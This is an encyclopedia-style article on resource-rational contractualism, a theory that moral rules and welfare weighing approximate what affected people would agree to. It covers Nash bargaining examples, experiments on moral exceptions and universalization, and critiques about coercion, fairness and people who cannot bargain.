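# Resource-rational contractualism: moral judgment as an approximation to agreement

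## How moral rules and weighing outcomes could approximate agreement

Resource-rational contractualism (RRC) is a theory in moral psychology about how people judge right and wrong when interests conflict. It holds that the ideal answer is whatever the affected people would agree to if they could bargain over it. People rarely have the time or information for such a bargain, so they use methods that need less of both and usually reach a similar answer. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) argue in *Resource-rational contractualism* that much of moral rule-following, and of weighing who gains and who loses, consists of such methods.

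The term "resource-rational" comes from cognitive science, where it describes a mind that makes the best use of limited time, information and computation. A rough method can therefore be rational if a more exact one would take more effort than its extra accuracy is worth.

Sydney Levine wrote the paper with Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman, and they circulated a preprint in 2023. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the accepted manuscript online on 28 October 2024. The journal prints short replies from other researchers with its main articles, and 27 of these commentaries came out on 25 June 2026. Levine and colleagues revised some of their ideas in a response published with them, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*.

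### Rules, outcomes and agreements

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an act wrong. Deontologists judge acts by rules, rights and duties, and hold that some kinds of act are wrong even when their results are good. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, most often the total welfare they produce. Contractualists hold that an act is permissible if it fits an arrangement that the relevant people would agree to. When the choice is between killing one person and letting five die, a consequentialist counts lives, a deontologist asks whether this kind of killing is forbidden, and a contractualist asks what principle all six people could accept.

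Contractualism has two main branches, as Le Pargneux (2025) explains in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*. One descends from Thomas Hobbes. Its best-known modern defender, David Gauthier, held that self-interested people have reason to accept moral limits because they benefit from cooperation. The other descends from Immanuel Kant and requires the parties to respect one another as equals. T. M. Scanlon, who belongs to this branch, calls an act wrong when it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject". Some philosophers reserve "contractualism" for Scanlon's view and call Gauthier's "contractarianism", but Levine and colleagues use "contractualism" for both. This choice matters because Gauthier's view lets bargainers press an advantage, which Scanlon's does not allow, and the mathematics that Levine and colleagues borrow is much closer to Gauthier's view.

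Psychologists had mostly studied the other two traditions. In Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, fast emotional reactions, which tend to yield deontological judgments, compete with slow deliberation, which tends to yield consequentialist ones. Many experiments show that people care about the act itself (whether someone caused a harm or merely allowed it, whether the harm was a means or a side effect) as well as about how many people benefit. Levine and colleagues accept those findings but dispute the explanation that two separate systems compete.

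Levine and colleagues take their subtitle, *A triple theory of moral cognition*, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism all condemn the same acts, so that their defenders are "climbing the mountain on different sides". On this view, agreement justifies moral principles, which can take the form of rules, and people decide which principles to agree on by considering their consequences. The philosopher who reviewed Parfit's *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubted that this removes much real disagreement, since Parfit needs assumptions about reasons and value that many Kantians reject. Levine and colleagues also treat agreement as the foundation, with rules and welfare built on it. Their theory can accommodate this doubt because it is about how minds work,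 and a mind's shortcuts can conflict with one another, and with the ideal, while still approximating that ideal.

### From conflicting interests to shortcuts

People have different goals, not all of them selfish, and how well each person does depends on what others choose. Game theorists call this interdependent choice. For example, two fishing crews that share a bay each want a large catch, but each loses if both take all they can. Levine and colleagues begin their argument by noting that psychologists, anthropologists, economists and biologists broadly agree that morality helps people handle such situations.

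Perfectly rational parties would bargain for mutual benefit, an arrangement that leaves every party better off than it would be without agreement, since any party that stood to lose could walk away.

People cannot negotiate over every armrest and parking space. Negotiation takes time, requires information about what others want, and uses up goodwill. According to resource-rational contractualism, people therefore rely on methods that approximate the agreement they would have negotiated but keep these demands manageable.

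This last step carries most of the risk. An arrangement can look like a bargain even if nobody thought about bargaining, because natural selection or the slow spread of customs may have produced it. Le Pargneux describes a theory of this sort by Jean-Baptiste André and colleagues, in which evolution shaped the moral sense to compute mutually beneficial deals. Levine and colleagues regard such accounts as compatible with their own, but think blind processes are too slow and rigid to explain how quickly people adjust. In the first months of COVID, many people followed blanket rules, such as isolating completely or wearing a mask at all times. They soon worked out exceptions for a small "pod" of friends or a sip of water on a plane. Biological evolution plainly did not produce these exceptions, but imitation might account for some of them. The example therefore makes it plausible that people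 reasoned about agreement, but doesn't show that they did.

According to the paper, the argument doesn't explain why people condemn acts that have no victim, or why they admire private virtues such as fortitude. It also doesn't explain the duty that parents feel towards their children, which the paper attributes to evolution.

### What rational parties would agree to

Many different deals can leave both sides better off, so "mutual benefit" needs sharpening. Levine and colleagues use a criterion that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Each party has an outside option, meaning what that party gets if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their outside options. For two parties with payoffs u₁ and u₂ and outside options d₁ and d₂, it maximizes

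(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

In the paper's example, two people have ten tokens to divide. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and neither gets anything without a deal. If the first person receives x tokens, the product of their gains is x · 2(10 − x), or 20x − 2x². This product is zero when one person gets all the tokens and highest when each gets five.

| Tokens to first person | First person's gain | Second person's gain | Product of gains | Total |
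| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $20 | 0 | $20 |
| 3 | $3 | $14 | 42 | $17 |
| 5 | $5 | $10 | 50 | $15 |
| 7 | $7 | $6 | 42 | $13 |
| 10 | $10 | $0 | 0 | $10 |

The largest total, $20, requires giving every token to the second person. A strict utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, would choose that row. But the first person gains nothing from it and has no reason to agree. The bargaining solution produces $5 less in total, but both people would accept it, and the authors think it probably also matches what most people would call a fair split.

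The 2 in the formula makes the product larger but does not move its peak, so doubling what every token is worth to one party does not change the division. This is why the Nash solution, unlike the utilitarian sum, does not give more tokens to whoever gets more out of each. The authors write that the solution gives more food to a larger person, who needs more of it for the same benefit, but this remark needs a qualification. If benefit rose in a straight line with food, the two would split it equally, as in the token example. The remark holds if people get full. When the smaller person can use only three of ten portions and the larger can use seven, the product peaks at three and seven.

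Outside options do move the peak. Suppose the second person could collect $4 elsewhere if the talks failed. The product becomes x · (2(10 − x) − 4), which peaks at x = 4, so the first person loses a token only because the second has an alternative. Wage negotiations work the same way. This is a serious problem for a theory that bases morality on bargaining, since some people have almost nothing to bargain with.

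Levine and colleagues rely only on the general pattern of bargaining, in which each party gains and the division reflects each party's position, and do not tie the theory to Nash's formula. Economists have proposed other solutions, and Gauthier at first preferred one that minimizes the largest relative concession. Real bargains also involve more than two people, take a long time, and sometimes lack anyone to enforce them. Levine and colleagues extend the general pattern from goods to rules, as when fishermen who share a fishery work out informal limits on who may fish where.

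### What moral rules approximate

The idea that moral rules are mental shortcuts is older than this theory. Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene, among others, treated them as low-effort approximations to maximizing welfare. For example, following the rule "don't lie" usually leads to good results, so people apply it without working out the consequences each time, and sometimes they go wrong as a result.

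Levine and colleagues accept that rules save effort and sometimes misfire, but they judge a misfire by what the people involved would agree to rather than by total welfare. Under the rule "split it evenly", the two people dividing the ten tokens end up with $5 less in total than they could have had, but the even split is exactly what they would agree to.

Contractualists find support for their standard in everyday rules. Property rules forbid taking bread from a rich baker to feed a poor customer, although the transfer would often raise total welfare, while a bargain between the two would probably end with the customer paying something. A promise binds even when breaking it would help one party more than it hurt the other, and the usual way out is for both parties to agree to drop it, as with a contract. A defender of the older, welfare-based view could reply that secure property and reliable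 promises may raise welfare in the long run, even where a single breach would raise it today. These rules therefore fit the contractualist account well but do not rule out its rival.

Levine and colleagues have a better argument from how people weigh outcomes. Someone who aimed at the greatest total welfare would count everyone equally in every setting, but people give some more weight than others, and the weights change with the setting. A kindergarten teacher puts the pupils' needs far ahead of an elderly parent's during school hours and reverses the order over the holidays. An agreement can explain that switch more easily than an impartial sum can, because the teacher agreed to look after the class only at work. Levine and colleagues concede that evolution explains favoritism towards relatives more simply, but their rivals have more difficulty explaining why the weights depend on role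 and setting.

### Nine ways to reach an answer

The theory describes two ways to reduce the effort of an ideal negotiation. First, the parties to such a negotiation discuss only the case in front of them, so they must start again next time unless they agree on a standard they can reuse. The standard may be welfare-based, meaning an agreed weighting of different people's welfare, or action-based, meaning an agreed rule that permits, requires or forbids a class of actions. Second, the parties must actually meet, but a person can avoid the meeting by anticipating its result. They can do this by simulating the bargain (the "model-based" approach) or by reusing the stored result of earlier bargains (the "model-free" approach). Both terms come from research on how people and machines learn to make decisions.

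Three ways of reaching an agreement, crossed with three things to agree on, give nine methods.

| | Hold the bargain | Simulate it | Reuse an earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A single case** | Negotiation on the spot | Virtual bargaining | Precedent |
| **Welfare weights** | Negotiation over weights | Implied valuation | Stored weights |
| **A rule** | Negotiation over rules | Universalization | Stored rules |

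Levine and colleagues explain virtual bargaining by asking whether a hungry office worker may take one of the granola bars he knows a co-worker keeps in her desk. The same case can illustrate the rest of the grid.

He could ask her, which is the ideal. She might tell him something he could not have guessed, such as that the last bar is her dinner, or offer terms, such as taking one now and replacing it tomorrow. If she is away, he can imagine what she would say. The law already uses this kind of virtual bargaining when it lets a doctor operate on an unconscious crash victim on the presumption that the patient would consent. Several experiments suggest that people judge other cases in the same way. Or he may remember that she said yes last Tuesday and treat today as the same situation. Relying on precedent takes almost no effort, but its reliability depends on how similar the two days are.

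The second row moves from the bar to how much weight each colleague should give the other's interests. Colleagues rarely discuss this explicitly, but public bodies do, such as the agencies that decide how to ration medical treatment. Ordinary people negotiate these weights through their emotions. If he has been taking bars all month, her anger is partly a demand that he give her interests more weight, and his remorse would show that he had accepted it. He can also foresee her anger and consider what she would conclude about his regard for her when she found the box empty. Levine and colleagues call this implied valuation.

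Because the weights are already settled, he can compare his gain with her weighted loss instead of imagining the quarrel. Suppose the bar is worth 4 units of welfare to him and losing it would reduce her welfare by 6. If, given their standing relationship, he counts her welfare at half his own, her loss weighs 3 and he takes the bar. If he counts her welfare equally, her loss weighs 6 and he leaves it. He still has to predict how the loss would affect her, so this method takes more thought than following a rule.

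The third row concerns rules. The whole office might meet and agree that nobody takes food from a desk without asking. Without a meeting, he can use universalization, which means asking what would happen if everybody took food from desks whenever they felt hungry. People would stop keeping any there, and everyone would be worse off, so he rejects the practice. Existing experiments show people using universalization to judge single acts. Levine and colleagues expect that people also use it to choose rules, but say that this still needs testing. Finally, he may just know the rule "don't take other people's food" and close the drawer. That takes the least thought of all nine methods, since he models neither a negotiation nor anyone's welfare. He need not have helped to make the rule, and may have learned it as a child or at his last job.

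A good rule covers enough cases to be worth remembering, but not so many that it is often wrong. A rule against robbing one woman in a particular café on May 7 would never be wrong, but it would save no effort. The rule "Don't do anything!" applies everywhere but is usually wrong. Rules also make it easier to know whom to blame or trust, because colleagues can see whether someone opened a drawer but not how much weight he gave to the owner's welfare.

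The methods build on one another. An answer reached in conversation can become a precedent and then an office rule. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) redraws the grid and treats its cells as points on a continuum. Asking her is the most accurate method, while using the stored rule is the least accurate and takes the least effort.

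Applying stored weights looks just like what psychologists have called consequentialist thinking, and applying a stored rule looks just like what they have called deontological thinking. Watching someone do either therefore doesn't show which theory is right. Resource-rational contractualism differs from the other theories only in what it claims about where the weights and rules came from and what people do when they stop working.

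### When a costlier method pays

A person with nine methods available needs a way to choose among them. The general principle is to spend more effort when the likely improvement in the answer justifies it. Levine, Franklin and colleagues turn this principle into a formula for AI systems. For people, the theory predicts more effortful judgment under three conditions.

An unusual case is one reason to look beyond a rule, because rules are stored answers that suit the kinds of cases that produced them. If the hungry worker is a diabetic whose blood sugar is crashing, the rule about desks wasn't made for his situation, and he would do better to think about what the owner would say. If the case is so strange that he couldn't reliably guess her answer, he would need to ask her.

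High stakes have a similar effect, because a mistake has worse consequences. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) report some direct evidence for this prediction in *Resource-rational moral judgment*. They varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas and found that people relied more on an effortful method, rather than a general rule, as the stakes rose.

The remaining condition is self-interest. Levine and colleagues imagine two coworkers who want the same vacant office. A seniority rule favors one of them, but the other has more leverage with the boss and so has good reason to call for a new negotiation. Unlike unusual cases and high stakes, which give people a reason to look for a more accurate answer, leverage gives them a reason to look for a more favorable one. The extra effort is rational for them but may not benefit anyone else.

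One commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), disputes the idea that effort and accuracy govern the choice. It argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which method people use, and points to the persistence and influence of stored answers. If people stick to a rule when they could easily think further, then habit or a preference for rules must be part of the reason.

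Someone who does reconsider a rule has to work out when it allows exceptions. Levine and colleagues suggest that people do this by running their model of bargaining in reverse, inferring from the rule what the people who agreed to it must have wanted. In a coffee shop, a customer who received the wrong drink may go back to the front of the queue, but a customer in a hurry may not, although skipping ahead might help both equally. The difference makes sense if the queue exists to make everyone wait about as long for a coffee, since the customer with the wrong drink has already waited.

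## Evidence that people reason about what others would agree to

Ordinary rule-following is consistent with every theory of moral judgment, so researchers have tested resource-rational contractualism mainly with unusual cases that familiar rules do not fit, where people have to work out an answer.

### A stranger's offer to Hank

Virtual bargaining, or imagined negotiation, began as an explanation of how people coordinate without talking. Suppose two players must each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get 10 and 9 points. If both choose B, they get 1 and 11, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The second player would do slightly better under B, but both can see that the first would never agree to it, so both choose A. A also has the higher total, but in other games players have chosen an option both would accept over the one with the highest total.

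In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make moral judgments by reasoning about what others would agree to. In their story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbor's property, such as painting the house blue. Property rules forbid this, but the neighbor might agree to it in return for a share of the money.

The researchers recruited 360 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and assigned 60 to each of six offers. Five of the offers were sums of money, from $100 to $1 million, and in the sixth Hank had to comply to save his son's life. Each participant judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house, and then said how much Hank would owe the neighbor afterwards. Another 100 people estimated the least an owner would accept to allow each kind of damage.

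Six accounts of moral judgment make different predictions about these answers.

| How people judge | Does a larger offer make the act more acceptable? | What should Hank pay the neighbor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict property rule | No | No prediction |
| Property rule that treats greater damage as worse | No | No prediction |
| Greatest total welfare | Yes | Any amount |
| Greatest total welfare, if extra money matters less to richer people | Yes | Half |
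| Hank's own preferences, including some concern for the neighbor | Yes | The cost of the damage, or the whole offer if the damage costs more |
| What the two would agree to | Yes | Half, or the cost of the damage, or the whole offer if the damage costs more |

Participants found the act more acceptable as the offer rose and less acceptable as the damage grew, which counts against both rule-based accounts. In a regression on the log odds of approval, the coefficient was 0.136 for the log of the offer and −0.212 for the log of the compensation an owner would want. The payments also fitted the agreement account. Many people split the money evenly, whatever the offer and the damage. Others handed over all of it, mostly when it would not cover the damage. For offers of $10,000 or more, payments that were neither half nor all of the money rose with the cost of the damage.

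No single rival explanation predicts all of this, but two of them together could. Some participants might have split the money to maximize welfare, while others paid for the damage out of concern for the neighbor. A second experiment with 163 people tested this combination. Hank can now earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger he picks from the phone book. That morning, he read that painters had repainted the house of another stranger, Carol, by mistake. To maximize welfare, Hank should take the money and give it to charity. If he cares about strangers' losses, he should treat Steve and Carol alike. Of the participants, 42.3% said he should accept and pay only Steve, about 10% wanted him to pay both, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol. Just 1.8% chose charity, while 41.7% said he should turn down the offer.

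The last experiment varied the person Hank would be bargaining with, a neighbor who was on vacation and could not be reached. Some participants read that the neighbor was reasonable and would probably agree, and others that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse even if the deal left him better off. With 145 participants, the difference between the two groups' judgments narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the researchers repeated the experiment with 582. This time, participants were clearly more likely to favor taking the money and sharing it when the neighbor was reasonable.

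In the first experiment, 59.7% of participants rejected every request they saw, showing no sign of bargaining. The effects of offer and damage still held among the 123 others in the analysis. Levine and colleagues accept that many of those who rejected every request may simply have followed the property rule. But some may have imagined the negotiation and assumed that the neighbor would be outraged. Researchers could distinguish the two groups by telling participants that the neighbor would gladly take the payment, since only strict rule-followers would still say no.

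### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Hank's case involves only one neighbor. Levine and colleagues doubt that people can imagine a negotiation among a whole town, and suspect that people use shortcuts such as universalization instead. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020) with "threshold problems", in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harmful if many do. For example, one person fishing with a powerful new hook makes no difference to a lake's fish population, but a whole village doing so could wipe it out.

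The question "What if everybody did that?" can't be meant literally, because it would then be wrong to become a dentist. (If everybody became one, society would collapse.) The researchers therefore propose that people ask what would happen if everyone felt *free* to do it. Most people have no wish to be dentists, so that freedom does no harm. What matters is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, which the researchers call n. Their model gives the probability that someone judges the act acceptable as

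P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)).

U(n) is the total welfare if all n people act, and U(0) is the total if nobody does. The number τ determines how strongly the difference between them affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. If n is large enough to ruin the lake, U(0) exceeds U(n) and approval falls.

In the main experiment, 608 people read about John, one of 20 vacationers at a lake, or about similar cases such as gathering mushrooms. John could fish with a new hook that is harmless if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will disappear if more than seven do. In one version, none of the other vacationers wants to use the hook. In the other, all 19 would like to but have decided against it to protect the fish. In both versions, John knows that he would be the only user and would do no harm. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable for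 him to use the hook when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everybody was.

To test whether participants had taken the 19 people holding back as a sign of a local norm, the researchers ran a version with 250 participants in which the others always held back out of loyalty to traditional fishing and only the lake changed. Approval of John's using a hook was 51% when too many hooks would destroy the fish and 93% when any number was safe. In another version, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out. Approval still fell from 71% to 42% when everybody was interested in using the hook, so people were considering the welfare of everyone at the lake and not only John's.

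As with Hank, only some people reasoned this way. When the researchers asked the same participants about several levels of interest, 55% always approved and 18% never did. The judgments of the other 27% changed mostly where the number of interested people crossed the threshold for harm. MIT News reports that in a study that included children aged 4 to 11, those as young as 4 could use this reasoning. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought it appeared only in adults, usually after training in philosophy.

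These results are strong evidence that some people universalize, but weaker evidence that they do so to approximate an agreement. The formula compares total welfare and doesn't include what each person would accept. Rule utilitarians, who favor the rules that would do the most good if everyone followed them, would expect the same pattern. Levine and colleagues note that both utilitarian and contractualist theories predict concern for everyone at the lake.

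### Exceptions and the purpose of a line

Whether Hank may break the property rule depends on what one neighbor wants. Other exceptions seem to depend on what a rule is for. For example, a customer who got the wrong drink may return to the front of a coffee-shop line, but a customer in a hurry may not skip ahead.

The theory holds that people find a rule's purpose by asking why others would have agreed to it, and the same reasoning can tell them about those people's circumstances. Levine and colleagues imagine a traveler in a village where anyone may take unlimited water from a nearby well but only one bucket a week from a distant one. Pregnant or sick villagers may take a bucket from the distant well every day. The traveler can guess that the distant water is scarcer and better, and perhaps safer to drink, because that would explain why the villagers agreed to the rule.

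A customer can reason about the line in the same way. A line meant to serve the most urgent cases first would sort people by need, as a hospital emergency department does. This one sorts them by arrival, which makes more sense if the aim is to share the waiting fairly. Knowing the purpose makes the problem much simpler, because the customer doesn't have to work out which arrangement would be best overall for everyone in the shop.

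Universalization, or considering what would happen if everyone did the same thing, gives the same answer. A line still works if everyone with a wrong drink goes back to the front, but it breaks down if everyone in a hurry skips ahead. Levine and colleagues cite studies by Awad and colleagues (*When is it acceptable to break the rules?*) and Kwon and colleagues as growing evidence that people use universalization to decide when they may break a rule. Other research on line-cutting links people's flexibility about the rules partly to contractualist principles.

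Such findings support the claim that people make exceptions in an orderly way, but they don't show that people discovered the line's purpose by asking why customers would have agreed to it. Most adults have stood in hundreds of lines and could have learned the purpose, or even the exceptions, from other people's complaints. An unfamiliar rule, like the one about the wells, would be a better test. Levine and colleagues describe testing such inferences as important future work.

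### Do people really imagine a bargain?

A judgment can match the result of a bargain for several reasons. Le Pargneux distinguishes claims about why morality evolved, how the moral mind is organized, and what reasoning a person goes through. The experiments with Hank mostly show such a match, which is compatible with different kinds of reasoning.

One of the 27 commentaries accepts that moral cognition is contractualist but denies that it works by simulating a bargaining process. The evidence doesn't rule this out. Participants could have used two ordinary rules, "pay for what you damage" and "split a windfall evenly". The first would explain why Hank owes Steve money but not Carol, and the two together would explain most of the payments in the first experiment. Levine and colleagues chose bizarre cases so that people couldn't match them to past ones, but a bizarre case can still fall under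 a familiar rule. The experiment with the reasonable neighbor is harder to explain with these rules, since the damage and the windfall were the same in both versions. However, it was more or less clear from the story whether the neighbor would agree, so participants had to care about his answer but didn't have to simulate a negotiation to find it.

More direct evidence comes from people's explanations and from asking them to imagine a conversation. Levine (2018) reported that participants used explicitly contractualist reasoning, though people's explanations may come after their judgments. Le Pargneux (2021) gave participants decisions with real incentives and asked some of them to imagine that the two affected people could talk and decide together. These participants made more characteristically contractualist choices. The result shows that people can reason this way and that doing so changes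 their answers. But the instructions also told them to pick what the two people would choose, which is a different question from what is right. The result also suggests that not everyone imagines such conversations unprompted, since the instruction should otherwise have made little difference.

The theory could survive if people rarely simulate bargaining. It already holds that they often reuse stored rules, precedents and welfare weights, and it would lose only the methods that rely on a mental model of bargaining. But it would then not explain as well how people handle new cases, which was one of its main attractions. It is also not entirely clear how elaborate a simulation has to be. In their paper on AI alignment, Levine and colleagues allow that a simulated negotiation could be as simple as choosing whatever gives the bargainers the greatest total benefit. If so, virtual bargaining and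 welfare maximization would sometimes be the same calculation, and no experiment on such cases could separate them.

Even people who imagine negotiations may do it badly. *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (2026) draws on research about egocentrism and other limits on people's ability to simulate a negotiation. Random mistakes are a minor problem for a theory of rough approximations, but a consistent bias towards oneself is more serious because the person then approximates the deal they would like rather than the one others would accept.

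Levine and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2024. They gave the example of someone who decides that his neighbor never liked his lawn anyway and would be glad to have bleach spilled on it. They also noted that people can misjudge in good faith, especially when a decision affects many people in uncertain ways. In their view, knowing that people bargain in their heads helps to explain such errors. That is reasonable, but their experiments could not show how common self-serving errors are, because the participants were judging Hank and had nothing to gain. *Reasonable social cognition* (2026) suggests studying whether viewing a situation from a distance and holding an inner dialogue help people reach reasonable judgments.

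The theory describes people storing, comparing and revising agreements, but it doesn't specify what form these "contracts" take in the mind. Another commentary suggests that people build them from reusable clauses, much as programmers build software. Ordinary programs are too rigid for this. Companies have tried writing contracts as code that executes automatically, and have lost millions of dollars when unforeseen cases arose. Human contracts handle such cases better, partly because they leave terms such as "unreasonable" open to interpretation. The commentators therefore favor probabilistic programs, which can represent a clause such as "this is fine if I am confident that you would want it".

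The blue-house model already contains a simple version of that clause. Owners differ in how much compensation they would want for a painted mailbox, so the researchers assumed that participants had in mind a sum that would satisfy about 90% of owners. Their findings did not depend on that exact figure. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since worked towards a fuller probabilistic model in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*. A precise account of how people store contracts would also make the theory easier to test, because it could predict, for instance, how many special cases people will remember before they replace them with a general rule.

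### Choosing between a rule and a bargain

If people can both follow rules and imagine bargains, something must determine which they do. If they bargained only when the rule would give the wrong result, they would have to work out both answers first, and the rule would no longer save any effort. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this problem has no straightforward solution, but they suggest that an unusual situation may itself prompt people to look beyond the rule.

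The setting may also matter. One commentator proposes that people first classify a situation as governed by rules or not, and that they favor rules in public places, among strangers, and wherever a failure to coordinate would have serious consequences. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, similarly suggest that people's judgments reflect bargaining positions when bargaining drives the interaction. In air-traffic control the stakes are very high, but people don't want pilots to work out what the other pilots would agree to. High stakes can therefore be a reason to keep to a rule, whereas under the theory they should encourage more effortful methods.

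The experiments also lend some support to Peter Kardos's objection, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, that effort and accuracy alone do not determine the choice. Most participants who read about Hank gave the same answer to all ten requests, and nearly three-quarters of those asked repeatedly about John never changed their minds. These look more like settled habits than fresh choices in each case. Levine and colleagues offer another explanation for the people who always refused Hank. Widespread rule-following makes cheats easier to spot and plans easier to make, so some people may value it highly even when the parties would agree to an exception.

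The evidence on stakes is also mixed. In the experiment by Wu, Ren and colleagues, most participants let Hank damage property to save his son, but many refused when only money was at stake, which supports the prediction. But according to another commentary, people in life-and-death dilemmas often keep to a rule against killing instead of calculating how to save the most lives. The commentators attribute this to reputation, because people who refuse to sacrifice someone seem warm and trustworthy, and others want them as partners.

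This finding is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. The theory's effortful method is to work out what people would agree to, and a person who would be killed to save five strangers might well refuse to agree. Someone who thought hard about the bargain could therefore reach the same verdict as someone who applied the rule. To test the prediction, researchers would need high-stakes cases in which the rule and the likely agreement support opposite verdicts. The theory already allows for reputation, because people may consider what an act would imply about how much they value others. But if people keep to a rule mainly to look trustworthy, they aren't choosing their method to get a more accurate answer.

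## Unfair bargains and people who cannot bargain

Hank's neighbor had something to bargain with because he owned the house Hank wanted to paint. Many people have far less, and some can't take part in a bargain at all. If the purpose of moral thinking is mutual benefit, people should feel that they owe little to these groups, yet they often feel that they owe the most to the weakest.

### A wage of $20

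Suppose a worker produces $100 a day for an employer and would otherwise earn $10. If the employer has no alternative, a wage of w leaves the worker w − 10 better off and the employer 100 − w better off. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of these gains, (w − 10)(100 − w), which peaks at a wage of $55.

Now suppose the employer could make $70 by hiring someone else. The employer's gain shrinks to 30 − w, and the product peaks at a wage of $20. The worker does the same work for much less money. Each extra dollar the employer could make elsewhere lowers the wage by 50 cents.

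| Situation | Worker's outside option | Employer's outside option | Wage | Each side's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer has no alternative | $10 | $0 | $55 | $45 |
| Employer can hire someone else | $10 | $70 | $20 | $10 |
| Employer can also punish a refusal | −$20 | $70 | $5 | $25 |

Both sides gain from the $20 wage, but many people would call it exploitative. Levine and colleagues discuss a similar worker, who accepts very low pay and poor conditions because nothing better is available. They concede that, on the most direct application of their theory, there is nothing wrong with the arrangement. They add that many people are also drawn to the roughly libertarian view that any arrangement is acceptable if everyone involved agrees to it. The theory explains that reaction well, but not the sense that the worker is a victim.

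They also doubt that people are as egalitarian as some experiments suggest. They cite a review by Starmans and colleagues, which notes that when people choose equal shares, the recipients are usually similar in effort, ability and desert. When those qualities differ, people tend to prefer unequal shares. Bargaining theory predicts the same if the qualities are signs of bargaining power, but they need not be. The worker's effort and output are the same at $55 and at $20, so someone who wants to reward effort has no reason to approve of the cut. A study could vary output and outside options separately. If people thought that only output should affect pay, their judgments of fairness would not be based on bargaining power.

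The last row of the table shows what happens when the employer can make a worker who refuses lose $20. In the formula, this threat counts like any other poor outside option and lowers the wage to $5. Each side gains $25 compared with no deal, but the worker ends up $5 worse off than if the two had never met. Levine and colleagues assume that parties to a bargain can walk away freely and that neither can back out alone once they have agreed. They leave open whether agreement explains moral judgment when someone is coerced or nobody can enforce a deal.

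A defender of resource-rational contractualism could exclude threats from the bargain, but would then need to explain why poverty may still influence it. In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Elizabeth Mullen and Christopher Bauman argue that a comprehensive theory must address both what people would agree to, given their alternatives, and whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. Their argument challenges the premise that the parties' starting positions can be taken for granted.

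Mullen and Bauman also think the theory neglects procedures. If a process is unbiased and consistent and gives people a voice, they often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject. A worker might be less resentful of a $20 wage after a fair hearing, even though the hearing doesn't change either side's alternatives. The theory could treat fair procedures as rules that people have agreed on, but it would still need to explain why those procedures matter apart from their results.

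### People with nothing to trade

Levine and colleagues ask, "Who has less 'bargaining power' than an infant?" Their evolutionary explanation of parents' duty to their children doesn't cover a passer-by who finds an abandoned baby. The passer-by isn't related to the baby and has nothing to gain from a deal, but most people would condemn them for walking on. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with the victims of distant disasters, and with the belief that people who have almost no bargaining power still have basic rights.

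The theory also sets aside "victimless" wrongs, such as consensual incest or eating certain foods, because nobody's interests conflict. Mullen and Bauman argue that a comprehensive theory would have to address concerns such as purity and loyalty. They think the theory mainly explains judgments of fairness, which is only part of morality.

Even when interests conflict, someone must decide who counts as a party to the agreement. Levine and colleagues ask whether children get a say when their parents decide who will pick them up, and whether other countries get a say in one country's carbon emissions. They leave this question to future work, but it is important because a deal can benefit everyone who negotiates it and ruin someone who was never consulted.

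Proponents of resource-rational contractualism offer some partial explanations for moral concern that bargaining wouldn't seem to require. One is that people extend a standard beyond the cases it was made for. A shop owner may treat a visitor from out of town as politely as a regular customer, because it isn't worth working out who will come back. This explanation is plausible for small courtesies but less so for large sacrifices, since the theory predicts more careful thought when the stakes are high. Someone considering whether to give a month's pay to famine victims has good reason to notice that the two sides will never bargain. If people still felt just as obliged after careful thought, the habit of extending a standard too far would not explain it well.

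Helping people who cannot repay can also earn givers a good reputation, because it shows others that they would make good partners. Levine and colleagues suggest this may help explain why large market societies, where people have many potential partners, show especially high concern for distant strangers. Reputation gives people a reason to be seen helping, but it doesn't so easily explain why someone would feel guilty about refusing to help when nobody could find out.

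Kuhlmeier and Dunfield argue in *The third axis* that the theory "starts too late", because people must identify reliable partners before they can make effective contracts. The wage example supports their point, since the employer's choice of workers affects the terms before any bargaining begins. Their argument adds to the theory more than it challenges it, and Levine and colleagues already allow that people might negotiate over what makes a good cooperator, such as loyalty to a group or generosity to everyone.

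However, the availability of partners leads Levine and colleagues to suggest, surprisingly, that people may feel stronger obligations towards those who have more alternative relationships. Under this theory, if two friends need the same help and one has plenty of other people to turn to, that friend has the stronger claim. If people consistently felt that they owed more to the friend with fewer alternatives, that would be evidence against the theory.

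### Bargaining without knowing one's position

The most promising explanation is that people bargain over general rules. Levine and colleagues point out that someone negotiating a rule for a whole society may be in a strong position at some times and a weak one at others, or may not know which to expect. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own circumstances. People in that position might agree to protect the weak, because they could turn out to be weak themselves.

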